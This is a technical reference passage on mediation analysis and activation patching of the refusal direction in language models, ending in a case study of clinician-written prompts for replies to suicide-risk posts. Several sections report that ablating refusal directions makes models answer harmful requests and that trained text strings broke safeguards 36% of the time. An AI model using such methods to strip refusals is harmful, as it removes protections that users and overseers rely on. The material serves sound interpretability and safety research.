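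The interaction could still be small. The team also proves that it is at most the size of the mediator's change times the size of the bypass's change times the largest curvature. A long prompt raises this limit, but most of what the prompt changes may not affect how the model uses the refusal direction. Researchers therefore have to use the two patches to measure the interaction for each prompt and model.

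The formula doesn't strictly apply when the comparison is with no text, because the added tokens have no counterparts to subtract. Four runs are still enough to measure the interaction, but $\delta_B$ is undefined. Comparing with neutral text of the same length would fix this. It would probably also shrink the bypass's change, since the two inputs would then match in length and layout.

### Self-repair

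Researchers knew about the problem behind L9H9's small total indirect effect before they described it in terms of interaction. They would disable a component that looked important and find that the model still gave the right answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found backup heads for the name movers in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that whole attention layers can also compensate for each other's removal during factual recall. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have made it better at working without them.

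Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text by replacing the output of one attention head at a time. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but the score falls by only 0.2 when the head's output is replaced, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families. On average, it only partly made up for the head's lost contribution, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes more than made up for it.

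Rushing and Nanda thought that perhaps 30% of self-repair came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before later components read it. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by the length makes the second entry 0.8. If we set the first entry to zero, the length falls to 4 and the normalized second entry rises to 1, even though we only changed the first. Lowering a large refusal projection could amplify the rest of the activation in the same way. Rushing and Nanda also traced some self-repair to a small set of neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote, and concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

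*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes compensation to "counterweights" that are always active, rather than to backups that switch on in an emergency. These counterweights oppose a signal, so deleting the signal also removes their opposition. The experiments used four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually varied those neurons' signal from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict, and measured how 81 later directions responded. An emergency backup would be expected to do nothing at first and then respond sharply, but 68 of the 81 directions changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation the paper examined.

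The evidence is good for this task, which has a single true-or-false answer, but a refusal unfolds over many tokens. If later layers do respond to the refusal projection in this way, a smaller patch won't avoid the compensation, because the compensation shrinks along with the patch. Perfectly linear compensation would also create no interaction. It would be another path from the projection to the answer, with a negative effect, and would lower both indirect effects equally, so it could not by itself produce a gap like L9H9's.

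Whether self-repair is a nuisance depends on what the researcher wants to know. A developer who fears that later training will stop a safety prompt from moving the projection should count any self-repair the model already does, since it would help after that change too. But if the researcher wants to know what the intact model normally relies on, self-repair can hide it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a puzzle from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but the bottle would have broken even if she hadn't thrown.

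### Path patching

An ordinary patch changes the input to every later component, while path patching changes the input to only some of them. For example, path patching could give one attention head at layer 20 the unprompted projection while everything else receives the prompted one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Either component A affects the output only through B, or A affects the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal.

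*Interpretability in the Wild* uses a version of path patching that first records the model's activations on both inputs. It then runs the original input with one head's output patched in from the other input and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, and saves the resulting input to the chosen receiver. A final run inserts the saved values at the receiver. Freezing the other heads prevents the patched head from affecting the receiver through them.

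Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They copy parts of the computation until each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network that computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$, this gives

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Setting $x_3$ to the other input while keeping the rest fixed changes only the path through both $f_0$ and $f_1$. The result is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense, which nobody could measure in a patient when there is a recanting witness.

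It is hard to know which routes to choose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of which routes a two-layer model uses to repeat earlier text, such as completing "N" with "athan" after seeing "Nathan". Keeping only those routes explained 28.2% of the behaviour, and adding more routes raised this to 48.6%. A language model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP blocks, and information can pass through or skip each one, which gives $2^{64}$ routes (about 18 quintillion), not counting movement between tokens. Nobody can test them all, so a path-patching result for a safety prompt would depend heavily on the researcher's initial guess about which routes matter.

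Path patching doesn't remove the interaction either, because two routes can meet in the same nonlinear component, where the effect of one depends on what the other carries. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that blocking the whole bypass gives the pure indirect effect, the measure on which L5H5 looks almost irrelevant.

### Patching several components together

If one component may compensate for another, the obvious test is to patch both together. Kadu and colleagues explain why patching each one separately can't replace this test. Suppose component A feeds component B. When only A is patched, B changes in response, and when only B is patched, A keeps its original value. Neither patch tests what happens when A has changed and B is set to a value that the change in A would not have produced, so separate patching misses any interaction that occurs only in those states. They compared the two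 designs in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, the measured mean square of the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large under joint patching as under separate patching.

Testing components separately can miss a large part of their joint effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small, and the margin between the right and wrong names changed by only 0.28 from its usual 2.57. When they also removed the eight backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. In the task about years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling one early MLP lowered the outcome by 0.374 and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 obtained by adding the separate effects.

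Larger groups of components can interact even when pairs don't. One backup head had an interaction of only 0.008 with L9H9 alone, but 0.596 with all three name movers patched together. Measuring the refusal projection at each of 32 layers separately would miss the interactions among every group of two or more layers, about 4.3 billion terms. Patching all 32 layers together captures their sum in a single run, though it can't show which layers are responsible.

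Some connections are much simpler. Kadu and colleagues changed an S-inhibition head, held a name mover's output fixed, and measured the effect of replacing that output. In the median run, the upstream change altered the effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. A replication on 24 new prompts gave a similar result, although the team treats the result as exploratory. So a head can interact strongly with the network as a whole but very little with another particular head, and the same might be true of a projection.

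Joint patching also requires the researcher to choose what to patch. Gong and colleagues' method finds backup heads by measuring which heads become more important once the main ones are removed. It recovered the known backup heads well, but the researcher has to supply the main ones. For a safety prompt, the researcher would start from the refusal direction and look for components that become more important when the prompt can no longer change the activation along that direction. Patching more and more of the network to avoid missing a backup doesn't work, because the measured effect eventually becomes the total effect and is no longer evidence about the direction.

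*Slaying the Hydra* combines joint patching with pinning, which holds some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. In the indirect-object task, the backup heads as a group had a larger total indirect effect than the main name movers (0.74 to 0.14), but with pinning included, the main name movers scored higher (1.16 to 0.60). When pinning was used to find important heads, however, pinning all the eligible later components gave worse results on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, the heads found this way were more specific to the task, but removing them did less damage and keeping only them preserved less of the behaviour.

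### Remove the interaction or report it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting a component's interaction with the rest of the network as a finding about the model, rather than treating it as an error. Many researchers would like a number that describes the component alone, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree that a truly modular account would have to explain the component's interactions and control for them.

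Their main argument is that the available ways of removing the interaction also remove things that matter. Ranking heads by the pure indirect effect leaves out most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Using nearly identical prompts makes the interaction small, but if both prompts contain a repeated name, the comparison no longer reveals the heads that detect repetition. Similarly, a researcher could reduce the interaction by comparing a safety prompt with a slightly weaker version of itself. The two patches would give closer results, but neither would measure the effect of adding the prompt.

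The case for reporting the interaction also has a weakness, because the value can be hard to interpret. A negative value often indicates redundancy and a positive one dependence on other components, but three of the eight backup heads did not have a negative interaction. The circuit in GPT-2 small is also unusually well understood and divides clearly into groups with different functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when functions are spread across many components, the values mix several relationships. We should therefore not expect the refusal direction's interaction to identify a backup mechanism by itself.

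Reporting both indirect effects still seems the better policy for a safety prompt. The prompt changes many things in the model at once, and the dependence among those changes is part of how it works. If the direction behaved like L5H5, steering it without the prompt would do nothing, yet the prompt would fail without the direction. If it behaved like L9H9, steering would work well, and the prompt would work almost as well without the direction. The two indirect effects together distinguish these cases, which a single share mediated can't do. A large gap between the two effects is also a reason to look for a second direction and patch both.

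## Whether the direction is the right variable

Consistency is the hardest to check of the assumptions that patching doesn't guarantee. A patch can break it by changing something besides the intended variable or by creating an activation that no input produces.

The direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example can illustrate both. Suppose the first entry of an activation controls refusal and the second records the topic. The safety prompt changes the activation from (0, 0) to (5, 0), which raises the projection from 0 to 3. Patching a projection of 3 into the run without the prompt gives (1.8, 2.4), an activation that perhaps no input produces. The refusal entry has reached only 1.8, and the topic entry, which the prompt does not change, has risen to 2.4. If the model refuses only when the first entry exceeds 2, the patch does not cause a refusal, and the researcher wrongly concludes that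 the prompt works by other routes. If the spurious change of topic triggers a refusal, the researcher wrongly concludes that the prompt works through the direction.

Refusal directions seem to encode more than refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ablated the difference-in-means direction in seven chat models. All seven then scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8, but only to 56.7 when they instead ablated a direction they had trained to have fewer side effects.

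### A patch that works through an unused route

A patch can also produce exactly the expected answer in an unexpected way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, demonstrates this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The output ignores $h_1$. It would respond to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is zero for every input. The signal travels through $h_3$.

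The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ mixes the ignored number with the inactive one. We patch it from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The projection is $5/\sqrt{2}$ in the first run and $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the second, a difference due entirely to the ignored number, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The output changes because the patch raises the inactive number from 0 to 2.

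$v$ looks like a perfect mediator. Changing the input from 1 to 5 has a total effect of 4. Patching $v$ either way gives an indirect effect of 4, the interaction is zero, and the share mediated is 100%. Patching $h_3$ also gives a share of 100%.

The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer in a chosen way. The direction was supposed to encode the position of the repeated name. They searched for it in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream just after that layer.

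| What the team patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
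| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Replacing the MLP's activation along one direction had a large effect, but replacing the entire activation had almost none. Removing the part of the direction that could not influence the MLP's output eliminated most of the direction's effect. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on what follows. A direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones also had a stronger effect, so the effect can't be evidence of something the MLP had learned.

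Refusal directions are less exposed to this problem. They lie in the residual stream, where the team found no direction that all later components ignore, and every earlier update at that token position passes through the patched activation. A difference-in-means direction is also computed by averaging activations, without training it to have an effect. But Arditi and colleagues did select their layer and token position by how well interventions there worked.

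### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and object to Makelov et al.'s test, interpretation and experiments. Some of them developed distributed alignment search.

They first applied the test to $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. The part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a sound direction.

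This result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and when we rescale the remainder to that length, the output reaches 5. The same happens for the supposedly illusory direction, because its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1). So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

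Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so finding such a component is no reason for suspicion. They note that a network computing $x - x + x$ can be described as copying its input in two ways. The small network fits this description if we change the axes. The direction $v$ contributes $+x$, the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $-x$, and $h_3$ contributes $+x$. They mediate 100%, −100% and 100% of the effect, respectively.

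Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their small network depend on the choice of axes. But they think hidden pairs of cancelling routes are an unlikely account of GPT-2, because almost any MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Mediation analysis can't settle this disagreement, since it starts from variables already chosen. It does suggest caution in practice, because changing the input to the small network always changes both cancelling routes together. A share of 100% for $v$ alone therefore can't be used to predict anything that will happen without a patch.

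The experimental objections are easier to assess. Wu and colleagues regard the search as a failure because the direction it found switches only 4.2% of answers. They point out that measuring how much of the right answer's lead is removed can be misleading, since a fall in its probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the lead without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to switch the answer. The objection to their factual recall results is stronger. They trained and tested each misleading direction on a single pair of facts, so it only needed to learn to return the other fact's answer.

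The two teams agree on where GPT-2 stores the name-position information. In the reply's own experiments, a trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for the MLP. They disagree about how to interpret an effect in the MLP when patching the whole MLP does nothing.

### Activations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study the second way of breaking consistency. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 5 around the origin. Both (5, 0) and (0, 5) are on its edge. Copying the first entry of (5, 0) into (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, about 7.1 from the centre. The team proves that patching coordinates will eventually produce such outliers for almost any shape except a box aligned with the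 axes. Patching a projection is the same operation after rotating the axes so that one lies along the direction.

They also measured the problem in three common methods, one of which adds a difference in means. In each, the modified activations were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. The interventions still changed behaviour as intended, so a high success rate doesn't rule out the problem.

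Some of these divergences are harmless. If whatever is unusual about an activation doesn't affect later layers, it doesn't affect the output either. Or suppose a model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 3. It will still refuse if the projection is changed from 7 to 5, even if 5 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of that activation. But the same edit could mislead a researcher who wants to know what happens in an intermediate layer, so whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

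A misleading divergence activates part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. The main example adds a difference in means, the same kind of vector as the refusal direction. The example's network has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive, and it predicts class A when their total is positive. The difference in means between classes A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

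| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

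Adding the difference moves both class B inputs into class A. But the first input changes class through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Moving its modified activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations brings the total back to zero. From the change of class alone, we would learn little about how the network normally recognises class A.

An edit that looks safe in one context may also cause problems in another. The team added a third class, C, and a number that depends on the context. The first edited input stayed in class A while that number was below 0.75 and switched to class C above it. Without the edit, the number would have had to reach 1 to cause the switch. Similarly, a refusal patch tested on short chat questions could act differently under a long system prompt.

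Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that train the direction they patch. Let $\hat h$ be the patched activation and $h_{CL}$ the average of natural activations that have the values the patch was meant to produce. They add the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

which favours patches that land near natural activations. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The resulting directions also transferred better to classes the team had left out.

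The team acknowledges that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden route, and that they have no general way to identify the harmful cases. Mediation adds a further difficulty because the crossed cell $Y(1, M(0))$ combines the prompt with a projection that the prompt normally changes, so by definition it diverges somewhat from ordinary prompted runs. Forcing the patched activation to resemble those runs would undo the patch. It is more useful to compare it with activations from a wider range of inputs, including other prompts that leave the projection low.

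### Whether refusal is one variable

A single projection can be the right mediator only if refusal depends on a single direction, and several experiments suggest that it depends on more than one. Wollschläger and colleagues trained vectors to serve as refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests but left its answers to harmless requests unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

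They then trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions so that every mixture of them with non-negative weights would also control refusal. They call the set of these mixtures a cone. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones with as many as five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as they added dimensions.

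Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. In one study, ablating one direction also moved the activations in later layers along the other, because the layers in between are nonlinear. If a researcher patches two such directions separately, each measurement may include some of the other direction's effect, so the two results may not sum to the effect of patching both together.

The team next required that ablating one direction leave the activations' alignment with the others unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions made the model answer harmful requests more often, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement. This is fairly good evidence that refusal has more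 than one mechanism.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The team used the difference-in-means direction to generate the refusals and harmful answers they trained on, so all of their directions depend partly on it. Training a direction for its effect on behavior may also find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the MLP experiment. To test whether inputs can change the activation along one of the independent directions, the team trained strings of text that suppressed it, and these strings broke the model's safeguards 36% of the time. So some inputs can change it, but these were built to do so, and no one has shown that an ordinary safety prompt does.

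The usual method for finding a refusal direction can't separate recognising harm from refusing, because it compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* added the two missing combinations: harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the formatting after it, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the resulting harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

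Steering along either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two directions. The team instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", although a direction that represented harm should have pushed it toward "Certainly".

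A safety prompt might make a request seem more harmful to the model, which would then lead to refusal, or it might lower the threshold for refusing requests that the model already recognises as harmful. Patching the refusal direction at the last token would give a large indirect effect in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would also have to patch the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. The answer may also depend on the model's training, since *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that deliberately couples the two directions.

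Refusals also differ by reason. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as questions about invented people. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts, each containing an unsafe request, an unanswerable question, and an answerable version of both. In six models, the average shifts from answering to refusing for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but training on knowledge refusals and testing on safety refusals gave only 58–63%. Much of the shift that accompanies a safety refusal therefore also occurs when the model refuses a harmless question because it can't answer it.

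Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found less overlap between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for refusing to reveal a system prompt. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.25 in Gemma 2 9B. Removing 250 features aligned with the first direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals to reveal the system prompt stayed at 100%. Removing 250 features aligned with the second lowered refusals to reveal the system prompt to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used only ten prompts per category to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test the removals.

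Their results also depend heavily on how the outcome is measured. The fall from 100% to 35% came from counting stock phrases. When a language model judged the answers instead, Gemma's compliance scores hardly changed, because most of the lost refusals had become evasive answers. In another test, the researchers added the harmful-minus-neutral direction to requests for the system prompt. The model still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions. A direction can therefore change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses, and someone counting phrases may mistake a change in wording for a change in refusal.

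However, Khindkar and Povarova report that Joad and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eleven refusal categories and found that steering along any of them produced refusal about equally well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that ablating one shared direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But in the same study, activations for wrongly refused harmless requests overlapped with those for answered requests for the same task. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, the written reasoning also carries part of the refusal. A shared direction probably exists and carries a lot of the effect, but it is less likely to carry all of it or to account for every kind of refusal a safety prompt might cause.

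### What a mediated effect leaves unnamed

If patching a direction removes a safety prompt's whole effect, with no interaction and no unusual activations, the researcher has shown that the direction carries the effect. This doesn't show that the prompt works by making the model recognise harm, because the patch would have given the same result if the direction represented a decision to refuse, a tendency to begin with "I'm sorry" or a suspicion of being tested.

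The choice of name has practical consequences. A prompt that improves recognition of harm should help on disguised requests that the model currently misjudges, while one that only makes refusal words more likely may fail there and also cause refusals that make no sense. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes a related point about why refusals fail when a harmful request is in coded form. The model may no longer represent the harm, which calls for better safety data, or it may represent the harm without acting on it, which calls for a repair at the point of refusal. Refusal rates can't distinguish these. The researchers tried to do so by reading the model's activations, but their evidence was only correlational, so they withdrew that part and made claims about behaviour alone. Similar caution would suit many papers that name a direction after the prompts used to find it.

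To choose between names for a direction, a researcher needs a case where each name would lead to a different expected result, such as the question about harm. A direction for recognising harm should produce "Certainly", a direction for declining to answer should produce no answer, and a direction for refusal words should produce "No". The refusal direction mostly produced "No".

A reader of the team's post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, so the "refusal" direction might not represent refusal either. The researchers replied that the name is "mainly a functional description" and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal. They added that without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", steering sometimes made the model decline and sometimes produced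 something like "No". So even when a direction reliably causes refusals, it can still be unclear what the direction represents.

Successful steering is especially weak evidence that a direction has been named correctly, because different vectors can have the same effect. Braun (2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*) used seven types of prompt to derive steering vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. If each type of vector had been given a different plausible name, the steering results would have supported all seven names.

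### Checks that would support a direction

A researcher should estimate the direction on one set of prompts and patch it on another set with different topics and wording. This guards against a direction that only fits its training examples, which was the flaw in the factual-recall experiment. It doesn't detect a direction that works through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction was of this kind, and its effect persisted on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

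Control directions show whether the effect is specific. When Khindkar and Povarova activated features aligned with harmful requests during 50 harmless questions, the model refused eight, while random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. Random controls are necessary but weak. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03, so a random direction will overlap very little with the directions the model uses. Related directions are a stricter test. For a safety prompt, these could include the harmfulness direction, a direction for another kind of refusal, and the difference between two harmless topics, with the change in activation matched in size. If intervening on one of them removes as much of the prompt's effect as intervening on the refusal direction does, the evidence doesn't favour the refusal direction.

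Patched activations should also be no farther from activations on a broad set of real inputs than two samples of those natural activations usually are from each other, and the patch shouldn't activate units that those inputs leave inactive. Patching the entire component provides another check. If that has no effect but patching a direction inside the component has a large one, as in GPT-2's MLP, the difference needs an explanation before anyone calls the direction a mediator.

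The most direct way to test consistency is to predict the effects of new prompts. Suppose lowering the projection by hand from 3 to 1, with the safety prompt present, reduces refusals by 50 percentage points. The researcher rewrites the prompt in several ways that keep its instructions but raise the projection only to 1. Refusals should be about 50 points lower with these versions than with the original prompt. Any rewording changes more than the projection, so a single version could miss the prediction for another reason. But if refusals hardly fall for any of the versions, the projection set by hand is not a good substitute for the one the prompt produces.

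## A worked case: clinician guidance and the refusal direction

Goel and colleagues ran something close to the four-run patching experiment on a real safety prompt, a protocol developed with clinicians for replying to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They measured whether the model refused to engage and whether its reply contained anything risky. The refusal direction's role was very different for these two outcomes.

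### When refusing is the unsafe answer

Refusing a harmful request is usually safe, but someone who writes about wanting to die is usually looking for support, and a model that declines to talk withholds it. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to write messages expressing risk factors for suicide and assess an open model's replies. Contrary to clinical best practice, the model became less likely to invite further conversation as the messages disclosed more risk factors. The researchers warn that this may discourage people from seeking help.

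Refusals aren't always harmful in this setting, though. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 professionals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the professionals rated refusals 4.07 on average and the users 3.64, both close to the midpoint. Goel and colleagues also accept that requests for self-harm instructions may need a firm boundary.

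Some developers already treat refusal and safety as separate outcomes in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low combined score, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can get a higher one.

### Four prompts and two outcomes

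Goel and colleagues tested eight models on posts from three sources: 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a self-harm dataset called SH-Detection, and 243 from X-Sensitive, a set of posts from X. Each model answered each post under four prompts. The plain prompt asked for a kind and helpful reply. The second added labels for the signs of risk in the post, the third gave the clinicians' protocol, and the fourth gave both.

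The protocol has three levels of concern. The crisis level requires the model to say it is concerned, acknowledge the person's distress, point to emergency help and a crisis line, encourage contact with someone they trust, and ask whether the person is safe. It also prohibits general advice and limits the reply to about 150 words.

GPT-5-nano judged each reply for refusal and risk, seeing only the post and the reply. It counted three kinds of reply as refusals: explicit statements that the model can't help, referrals elsewhere that ignore what the person wrote, and sympathy so generic that it would fit almost any post. For risk, it answered 29 yes-or-no questions adapted from the rubric for replies to family caregivers in *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The questions cover inattention to distress, stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement with harmful beliefs, and overconfidence.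 A reply counts as risky here if the judge flagged at least one item.

These are the percentages for three of the models on the Reddit posts:

| Model | Outcome | Plain | Labels | Protocol | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Refusals | 21.5 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| | Risky replies | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals | 12.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| | Risky replies | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
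| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Refusals | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| | Risky replies | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Labels alone nearly eliminated Llama's refusals but made its replies riskier. The protocol and labels together reduced risk in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. In MedGemma, they cut the rate of risky replies by 60.6 percentage points without changing the refusal rate, so safety can improve greatly without fewer refusals. The refusal direction may still play a role in MedGemma, because moving activations along a direction can change a reply without changing whether it is a refusal.

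### Subtracting the shift and adding it back

The team intervened on activations in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that refused most often. They computed a refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, none of them about suicide or self-harm. Ablating this direction in Phi cut refusals of other harmful instructions from 95% to 12%, while ablating a random direction left them at 94%.

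They then measured how far the guided prompt lowered each post's projection and averaged the results to get a single number, $g$. In Phi, at layer 16, $g$ was 7.72 on the Reddit posts. With $\hat r$ as the unit refusal direction, the test consists of two opposite changes at that layer:

$$h' = h - g\,\hat r \ \text{ with the plain prompt}, \qquad h' = h + g\,\hat r \ \text{ with the guided prompt}.$$

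If guidance reduces refusals by lowering the projection, the first change should reduce refusals without guidance, and the second should restore some refusals even with guidance.

The guided prompt combined the protocol and labels for the Reddit posts and used the protocol alone for the other two datasets. So the four cells of the mediation analysis are not the four prompts. They are two of the prompts, each with and without the shift. The results for Phi on 646 Reddit posts were:

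| Run | Cell it approximates | Refusals | Risky replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | $Y(0, M(0))$ | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Plain prompt, minus $g$ | $Y(0, M(1))$ | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Guided prompt, plus $g$ | $Y(1, M(0))$ | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| Guided prompt | $Y(1, M(1))$ | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Random shifts of the same size had little effect on the refusal rate, leaving it at 32.8% with the plain prompt and 1.1% with the guided one. The fall to 15.2% and the rise to 10.5% are therefore fairly specific to the refusal direction.

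Goel and colleagues don't divide the total effect into direct and indirect parts. The following decomposition is this reference's calculation from their percentages, in percentage points:

| Effect of guidance | Refusals | Risky replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | −33.6 | −41.8 |
| Pure indirect effect | −20.1 | +12.7 |
| Total indirect effect | −8.8 | −0.8 |
| Pure direct effect | −24.8 | −41.0 |
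| Interaction | +11.3 | −13.5 |

### Part of the refusals, almost none of the safety

The direction mediates 60% of the fall in refusals by the pure indirect effect and 26% by the total indirect effect. The two figures differ mostly because the refusal rate can't fall below zero. The shift alone removed 20.1 points and the other changes alone removed 24.8, which add up to 44.9, but only 35.3% of the plain replies were refusals. The interaction therefore had to be at least +9.6 points. For some posts, either change alone was apparently enough to get the model to engage.

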